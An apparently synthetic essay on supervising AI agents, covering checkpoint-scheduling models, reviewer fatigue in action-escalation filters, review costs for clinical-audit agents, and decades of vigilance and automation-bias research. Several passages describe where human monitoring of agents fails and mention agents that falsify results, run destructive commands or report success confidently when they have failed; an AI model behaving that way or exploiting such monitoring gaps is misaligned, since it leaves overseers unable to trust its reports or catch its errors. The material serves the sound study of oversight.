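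An engineer can lose by either underestimating or overestimating how long an agent can work unattended. If an agent can work for 45 minutes but she checks it every 15, her fan-out is 4 instead of 10. If the agent goes wrong after 15 minutes but she leaves it alone for 45, she can run ten agents, but each does useful work for only 15 minutes out of every 50. On average, three of the ten are doing useful work at any moment, the same number as if she ran four agents and checked them every 15 minutes. The other seven are waiting for her or doing work she will have to throw away.

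It is harder to estimate how long an agent stays on course than it was for the simulated robots, which stopped when they hit an obstacle. The agent that charged 11 June at the wrong rate carried on and finished the job. METR's time horizons don't provide this estimate, since they measure the difficulty of tasks. The engineer has to learn it from her own checks, and she learns slowly if she checks only at the end.

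### Where to put checkpoints

Checking only at the end also lets an early mistake spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three commercial agents for jobs such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. But they didn't want to check everything either, and one said that if every step needed inspecting, "I'd rather do it myself".

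People mostly handled errors in the same way. They checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, then corrected the agent's instructions and had it redo the work from that step on. Zhou and colleagues based a model on this pattern of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. The model chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time until the whole task is right.

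The model starts from the last step that the person has verified and considers each later step as the next possible checkpoint. For each one, the expected time is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the work at the checkpoint;
- the probability that every step so far is right, times the expected time to finish from there;
- for each step where the first error might be, the probability that it is there, times the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work and then finish from the last good step.

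A computer works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint from each position. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model puts a checkpoint after nearly every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when the agent gets 99% right. Checkpoints cluster around the steps where errors are more likely.

A square-root rule gives a rough answer without a computer. It is an approximation, and it works best when an agent seldom makes more than one error between checks. Suppose, as Zhou and colleagues do for image editing, that confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing takes 3 seconds a step, redoing takes 10 seconds a step, and the agent gets 9% of steps wrong. With a check every *n* steps, confirming costs 10 ÷ *n* seconds per step. An error falls about halfway between two checks on average, so the person diagnoses about *n* ÷ 2 steps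 and the agent redoes about as many. This costs 0.09 × 13 × *n* ÷ 2 seconds per step. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to confirm ÷ (error rate per step × time to diagnose and redo a step)).

With these numbers, the interval is √(20 ÷ 1.17), or about 4.1 steps. The full model also gives four steps for a very long task with the same numbers. The spacing doesn't have to be exact, because halving or doubling the best interval adds only about 25% to the combined burden.

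The rule also implies that as agents improve, the time spent checking them falls more slowly than their error rate. If a check takes an engineer 5 minutes, the agent makes an error every two hours, and each minute of spoiled work takes a minute to fix, she should check about every 35 minutes. If errors become four times rarer, she should check about every 69 minutes, which only halves her checking time.

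Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*, once with intermediate checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted the errors and fixed the agents' speed. Intermediate checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

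Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error, but at the accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of such tasks would contain none. Extra checks on those tasks would only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

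The experiment measured completion time, not attention. Participants spent 78% of the average run waiting for the agent to work, and much of the time saved came from the agent redoing less work. That redoing takes little attention from someone who answers email in the meantime. If only the diagnosis counts, the square-root rule gives a check about every nine steps instead of every four. But each check also requires that person to leave their email and remember the task, which participants watching a single agent didn't have to do. For both reasons, someone running many agents should probably check each one less often than this schedule recommends.

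The model also assumes that a person who looks at a faulty result always notices the fault. In five of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, people failed to identify an error. In three of those, they saw that something had gone wrong in *Overcooked* but missed the original mistake because they expected the agent to recover. The model also counts only time, so it cannot represent other harms, such as a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

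Some evidence suggests that serious errors tend to come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person at an early checkpoint would therefore often have had something to find.

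These figures need some caution because a language model annotated the runs. It was instructed to record the earliest fault that led to the failure, which makes the median earlier. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often an early check would have been wasted. Still, the figures fit Zhou and colleagues' results, and together they support at least one check soon after the agent starts. Rerunning the work from that point often won't be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 runs, and in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

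### A reviewer who tires

In the models so far, each check is as good as the one before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose catch rate falls as requests accumulate. An automatic filter gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and escalates the rest to the reviewer. Escalating more actions leaves fewer dangerous ones unreviewed, but it also tires the reviewer.

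In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, which Turan calls her capacity. After that, her catch rate drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, her catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, of which 83 needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the filter escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the filter escalated everything.

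Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. Experiments have measured a fall in catch rate over a session, but they don't establish this particular curve. Turan also used language models as raters, prompting them to act as cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded reviewers. They agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The pragmatic rater called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan himself labelled which actions counted as dangerous. He describes the result as a property of his model, not a finding about real reviewers.

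The peak depends on both the reviewer's fatigue and the filter's ability to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. The reviewer's catch rate never falls below 20%, so escalating one more action always gives some chance of catching a danger. If the filter chose actions at random, escalating everything would still be the safest policy. Escalating less helps only because the filter removes a larger share of the safe actions than of the dangerous ones, so the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones while she is fresher. Turan's filter separated the two only crudely, and it had to escalate almost every safe action to avoid missing any dangerous one.

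The model also gives all 125 requests to one person without a rest. Under the same formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each would stop every dangerous action. A firm could therefore read the result as a reason to hire more reviewers or spread the requests over several days. The case for escalating less is strongest when reviewers are scarce and the filter is good.

Turan credits earlier work for both main ideas. FALCON, a method for deciding when a machine should pass a case to a human expert, introduced expert fatigue, modeled with curves from psychology. DeCCaF treats each expert's error rate as fixed, but accounts for how serious different mistakes are and how many cases each expert can handle. Turan's contribution was to apply these ideas to approving agents' actions.

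### How much review a reliability target requires

A firm may prefer to start from the reliability it needs and work out how much human review will achieve it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys failed within 48 hours of a scan. It gives a verdict and states how confident it is. The firm accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician, so that

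reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if the lower end of the margin of error for its score on the test cases was above 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of audits, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewers would spend about 65 hours per thousand audits with GPT-5.4 and 49 with Sonnet 5.

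The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Given one of each, GPT-5.4 was more confident in the right one about 60% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 68%, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. On the test cases, this left about 78% of GPT-5.4's accepted verdicts correct and about 84% of Sonnet 5's. If two agents are wrong equally often, the one whose confidence better predicts its errors takes less of its supervisor's time.

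The exact percentages depend on details that have little to do with the agents' quality. Some systems used only a few confidence levels, so a firm couldn't set the threshold where it wanted. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3, and the two were equally accurate when Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's answers and only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was far beyond the target. They warn that the amount of review required at a single target is a noisy measure for comparing systems.

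They also assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. For the same policies to qualify, reviewers would have to be right at least 67.7% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 80.5% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 therefore sends more cases to reviewers and also needs them to be more accurate. If reviewers tire roughly as Turan assumes, the extra cases would make them less accurate, and the real difference between the two systems would be larger than the ten-percentage-point gap in the share of cases sent for review.

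At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases, largely because Chatrath and colleagues added a five-point safety margin when they chose thresholds, which raised the working target to 90%. They had also assumed that reviewers had a 90% success rate. Verdicts accepted without review were always less accurate than that, so only reviewing every case could reach the working target. To exceed 90%, a firm would need better reviewers, or agents whose most confident answers were right more than 90% of the time.

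## Research on monitoring machines before AI agents

Turan assumed a rate at which reviewers tire, and Zhou and colleagues assumed that a person who looks at a faulty result notices the fault. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people watch for rare events, and since the early 1990s, how well they watch machines that usually work.

### Mackworth's clock

British radar observers in the Second World War flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

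Mackworth's volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in steps and occasionally took a double step. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, they usually watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double step, which happened about twelve times in half an hour. If the hand moved once a second, about one step in 150 was double. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

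Psychologists still disagree about what declines during long periods of monitoring. An engineer watching a log might lose the ability to tell a dangerous command from a harmless one, or she might still see the difference but want more evidence before she interrupts. Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, psychologists at Dalhousie University doubt that watchers lose the ability to tell the difference as often as others have claimed, partly because they raise so few false alarms. They add that someone who has looked away or started daydreaming responds to nothing, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of lost ability and greater caution about interrupting.

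People also miss more signals when harmless events go by faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, so a fast agent's log should be harder to watch than a slow one's. The evidence on watching several things at once is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal onwards. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, it hardly declined over several hours, but people missed signals throughout.

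### Rare targets

When an engineer reads proposed changes one at a time, each change waits until she has decided, so she isn't keeping watch in Mackworth's sense. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people a task closer to hers, which was to look at cluttered pictures one after another and judge whether each contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

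In 1,000 pictures, people would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare. Tools became 50 times rarer, but missed tools became only about 12 times rarer. By analogy, if an agent made fewer errors, fewer would go undetected, but that would still be about four times as many as if the reviewer had kept catching the same share of errors.

The effect is much stronger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from a game in which players screen airport baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer with a good overall catch rate may therefore be poor at catching a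 rare kind of fault, such as a test that runs on live data.

People miss rare targets for several reasons. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises evidence that people want more proof before they report a rare target and give up looking sooner. Some misses are hasty key presses. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people caught many of their own mistakes. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that corrections helped much less with realistic baggage images. A button that lets an engineer take back her last approval is probably worth having, but it only helps if she realises her mistake.

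### A machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who had to monitor an automatic system while doing other work. In two experiments, 40 people spent four half-hour sessions at a flight simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

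After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine stayed constant were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Later accounts usually say they caught about 33% on average, compared with 82% for people whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether the routine was constant or changing.

So complacency, unlike the vigilance decrement, depends on having something else to do, and people delegate work to agents so that they can do other things. An engineer might notice an agent's failure when watching it is her only task, but miss the same failure while answering email. Similarly, the safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash was looking at her phone.

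### Silent failures and false instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressed buttons in response to events on a map or a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave false instructions for another six.

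Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with a computer aid overlooked 41% of the events the aid missed, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, although the gauges contradicted those instructions.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
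| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 false instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The students without an aid had no false instructions to follow, so they count as right on all six.)

The aid raised the total number of correct responses by five, adding about eleven where it worked and losing about six where it failed. It was therefore worth having only if a mistake it caused did less than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake it prevented. That may well not be true of an agent that saves an engineer from many small slips but occasionally overwrites paid invoices.

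The experimenters also found no sign that the aid freed any attention. Students with the aid steered no better than the others and found the work just as difficult. They underestimated the aid, thinking it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". Telling an engineer that an agent makes mistakes will probably not be enough to make her check its work.

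Professional pilots made similar errors. In a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. They had five other indicators, and afterwards they wrote that the display alone wasn't enough to justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing confirming evidence that wasn't there. Someone investigating an agent's mistake should therefore be careful about relying on a reviewer's statement that she checked the agent's work.

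### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Mackworth had already shown that people are bad at watching, and automation removes the practice they need to take over.

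Bainbridge thought that operators who monitor an automated process lose manual skill and find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. New operators never build up that knowledge, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Operators also lack knowledge of the current state of the plant. They used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an engineer who has to rescue a failed run gets no such preparation.

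She also noticed that when a firm uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, like the engineer who sees $49 on an invoice and finds it plausible.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. But firms tend to spend less on training as their agents improve. Her evidence was mostly examples from industry, so the essay doesn't establish how quickly skills fade. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this in people who use AI.

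### Whether it is rational to look less

Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as novices, but only when other tasks competed for attention, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts and novices, whether they worked alone or in teams. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent this bias.

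They attribute both effects to attention. A busy person shifts attention from the machine to tasks that visibly need it. As long as the machine works, nothing bad follows, so she learns to look even less. She may stop looking at the gauges, or look at them without taking in what they show. The second would help explain why the pilots remembered evidence they hadn't seen.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove that anyone monitored too little. Nobody can look at everything all the time, so even someone with a perfect schedule will miss some failures. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often that person should have looked and then show that they looked less often. An engineer who follows the square-root rule for checkpoints will look less often at a more reliable agent and notice some failures later than before, without having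 done anything wrong.

This is a fair criticism of the 1993 experiment, which counted missed malfunctions without establishing how often a person with three tasks should look for them. But it doesn't explain all the results. For some of the people with a constant routine, that routine was always poor, which should have given them good reason to keep looking. Skitka's students believed that their aid missed almost one event in five, and they still overlooked many of the events it missed.

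For a firm, the dispute matters mainly because it affects which remedy to choose. If a supervisor rarely checks because checking takes a lot of effort and failures are rare, urging her to be more diligent won't help. The firm has to make checking easier or give her fewer other things to do.

### More automation, worse failures

People might watch a machine more closely if it did less of the job. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that had varied the degree of automation, which is higher when the machine takes over more of the work and when it chooses and carries out actions as well as helping a person understand the situation. With more automation, people performed better and had less to do while the machine worked, but performed worse when it failed. This harm was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. The same step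 separates a chatbot that explains a billing fault from an agent that fixes it.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation failures to falling trees. The more a machine does, the worse the consequences when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. He suspects that people lose track of the situation when a machine does more, but cautions that the combined experiments gave only weak, correlational evidence for this.

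Wickens also describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. Some people steered it by hand, some followed a guide line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked, the system received wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The people supervising the autopilot had performed best in routine trials but did worst when it failed. The guide line alone had improved routine performance, and its failure hurt performance very little.

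Lowering the degree of automation gives up some of the benefit, so Wickens and his colleagues tried showing people more of the information the machine was using. In their experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks in which the aid worked perfectly, it recommended a climb into the path of another aircraft. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side. These participants handled this first failure much better than the others, and did slightly better even when the aid was right.

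The extra display showed the altitudes, so participants could see the conflict without relying on the aid's reasoning. An agent's written explanation of its own work provides a different kind of transparency, because an agent that has misread the contract will probably repeat the misreading when it explains the invoice. A screen showing the contract clause beside the days billed would be closer to the extra display.

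### Warnings that doctors click through

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can usually override a warning with a click. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found an override rate of about 90%.

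Overriding a warning can be the right decision. Wong and colleagues (2018) assessed about 2,400 overridden warnings in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones led to 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 overrides, compared with 2.7 for the appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, fewer than a fifth of the total, therefore accounted for more than half of these injuries. Neither an override rate nor the share of an agent's requests that an engineer approves shows how many of those decisions were appropriate or how much harm the others caused.

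Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians stop responding to reminders and warnings. For each additional reminder in a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one, and they were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. But the study found no sign that clinicians responded less to a new warning as the months passed, or that a heavy workload alone made them respond less. This supports removing duplicate requests before anything else. It also suggests that a single fatigue curve, such as Turan's, may leave out an important factor, which is how many of the requests contain new information for the reviewer.

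Doctors have an advantage over people who supervise agents because the software's alerts concern orders they have just written for patients they know. An engineer asked to approve an agent's action didn't choose that action and may not have followed the run.

### What helped in tests

Breaks work well against the vigilance decrement. The Dalhousie review reports that Mackworth reduced or eliminated the decline by giving people a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on their performance, but that urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

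Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether briefly returning a task to people would reduce their complacency. People in a flight simulator monitored an automatic engine check over three half-hour sessions. Partway through, some of them did the check by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. By 2000, psychologists considered this effect well enough established to build a computer model that reproduced it (*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, 2000). An engineer might get a similar benefit from fixing one fault in ten herself, which would also give her the practice that Bainbridge worried people would lose.

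Varied reliability had the largest reported effect, raising detection from about a third to about four-fifths, but no firm would make its agents unreliable on purpose. A firm could instead plant known faults in its agents' work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method in a search for rare letters. They added trials that they knew contained a target and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People then missed fewer of the rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained that same target. The added trials changed which features people looked for but didn't make them inspect more items. So planted billing errors would probably help a reviewer find other billing errors but do little to help them notice deleted files.

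Experiencing failures during training helps to some extent. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had encountered rare failures of a diagnostic aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In a second experiment, Skitka taught some participants about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after the usual training, but overlooked just as many of the events that the aid missed. The result for false instructions is better than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion suggests, while the result for missed events is consistent with it.

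Several of the obvious remedies did nothing measurable in the same experiment:

- telling people that they must verify every instruction;
- adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen;
- having a second person share the monitoring.

The second person also had multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other task might have helped more. Still, the result is discouraging for firms that rely on a reminder under the chat box or a second signature. In Mosier and colleagues' study, making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

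### Reading text and code

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, and the students' gauges returned to normal after ten seconds. An agent's proposed change stays on the screen until someone deals with it, so an engineer can take a break and then reread it. The vigilance decrement is therefore a problem mainly for people who watch agents live. The search experiments are a better guide to end review, because people in them decided for themselves when to stop looking.

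However, the older experiments measured whether people noticed a signal they could easily recognise, such as a gauge in the red zone. They don't show how often an attentive reader recognises a subtle error in code. An engineer can give her full attention to the line that assigns 11 June to the old plan and still see nothing wrong with it.

The students in the experiments also had an independent gauge that was always right and could be read at a glance, yet many of them didn't check it. People supervising an agent often have no such independent source, because the agent may have written the code, the test and the summary. When they do have one, such as a contract, checking the agent's work against it takes much longer than reading a gauge.

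The reliability of AI agents is harder to compare with that of earlier automation. An agent's success varies a great deal from task to task, which should keep a supervisor alert if the 1993 results apply. But the participants in that study could see for themselves when the routine had missed a malfunction. If an agent reports success in the same confident tone whether or not it has succeeded, someone who only reads its reports may think it is equally reliable on every task.

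The results on rare targets also apply to only some of the problems a reviewer looks for. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the longer research tasks on their own, so a reviewer there finds many ordinary failures and has good reason to expect them. Destructive commands and falsified results are presumably much rarer, and a reviewer who has become good at spotting failed tasks may still miss these, as the players missed the rarest items in the baggage.

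## Experiments on people and AI working together

The older experiments measured whether people noticed a machine's mistakes. Most researchers who study people and AI ask more broadly whether the two together do better work than either would alone. An engineer working with an agent might fix more billing faults than she would by herself but fewer than the agent would without her, which would mean that her supervision made the work worse.

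### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper uses "human augmentation" for cases where a person with AI beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary.

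People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On the measures the experimenters chose, it would usually have been better to let that one do the whole job.

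The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The pairs scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone on these tasks, and 0.19 above it on creation tasks, such as writing a text. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to distinguish that gain from zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two decisions.

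Supervising an agent involves both creating and deciding. The agent creates a change to the billing program, and the engineer decides whether to accept it. So even if AI makes people better at creating things, they may not be good at deciding whether to accept an agent's work.

A much larger synthesis has since found the loss again, this time in studies of generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all absent from the 2024 analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The margins of error of the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the gap hasn't clearly widened. Before this synthesis, the loss looked as if it might disappear with better AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about overseeing AI systems, points out that the 2024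 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters test the AI by itself. Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. When an AI from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and found no wrong numbers. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains.

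These averages aren't enough reason for a firm to remove the supervisor. Law or safety may require a person, and then the relevant comparison is between the person working with AI and the person working alone. Most of the experiments also measured ordinary accuracy or quality, so an engineer who slightly lowers an agent's average performance but once a year stops it from deleting a database would seem to make the results worse.

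### When overruling the AI helps

If the person has the last word, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the result depends on which of the AI's answers she changes:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + errors corrected − right answers spoiled.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. People were worse than the AI at detecting fake reviews but better at identifying birds. The table shows the results per 100 cases. The numbers of corrected and spoiled answers are invented to fit the real totals.

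| | AI alone | Person alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 6 | 10 | 69 |
| Birds | 73 | 81 | 20 | 3 | 90 |

With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but they would have reached 73% by accepting every AI answer. With the birds, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone. To do better than the AI alone, a person has to correct more of its wrong answers than she spoils right ones. If she is more accurate than the AI, then to improve on her own accuracy as well, her corrections have to outnumber the answers she spoils by more than the gap between her accuracy and the AI's. For the birds, that means at least nine more corrections than spoiled answers per 100 answers.

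So she has to know when to overrule the AI, and people who are worse than the AI at a task also seem to be worse at judging when to do so. In the 2024 analysis, pairs beat the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People still improve most over working alone when the AI is stronger than they are, because even someone who overrules it badly can benefit from most of its right answers.

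As an AI improves, a supervisor whose skill stays the same can go from helping to harming, because the AI makes fewer errors for her to correct and gives more right answers that she might change to wrong ones. Suppose she corrects 60% of its errors and makes 4% of its right answers wrong. If the AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, she corrects 60 errors and introduces 36, which raises the number of right answers to 924. If it gets 950 right, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 38, which lowers the number from 950 to 942.

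Whether that makes her harmful depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. In the second case she spoils 38 answers to correct 30, which is worthwhile if each error she corrects would have done more than about 1.3 times as much damage as each error she introduces. Overwriting invoices can easily do that much more damage than refusing a harmless command.

Experts also misjudge when to defer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, cites research in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on much the same information. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored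 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Deciding beforehand who does what can avoid the problem, because nobody then has to choose between two complete answers. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few to show a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the labour was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and that they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests.

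The best medical example is a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also describes. In half of the trial, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other half, an AI rated the scans, and most of those with low ratings went to only one radiologist. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would have revealed extra misses, were no more common with AI. Here AI did extend human attention, by directing it to the scans most likely to need it. That is more like escalation than like an engineer reading everything an agent produces.

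### Advertisements, products and software

Most of these experiments gave people an AI that advised them, but Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested one that could act. In October 2024, they gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly assigned them to work with another person or with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit an advertisement.

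People working with an agent each produced 50% more advertisements than people working in human pairs. A human pair still produced more in total because it has two workers, so the agent replaced only part of a second worker's output. For example, if each member of a human pair makes four advertisements, the pair makes eight, while one person with an agent makes six.

A separate group of raters scored the text from people with agents about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the pictures about 0.1 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million views. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. The advertisements that people made with agents were more alike.

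People working with the agent made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves but sent 56% more messages. Per advertisement, they sent about as many messages as people in human pairs. So the agent saved them a lot of typing but hardly any of the work of discussing what to do. Ju and Aral's trial shows what happens when an agent replaces a human colleague. It can't establish either augmentation or synergy, because no person or agent worked alone.

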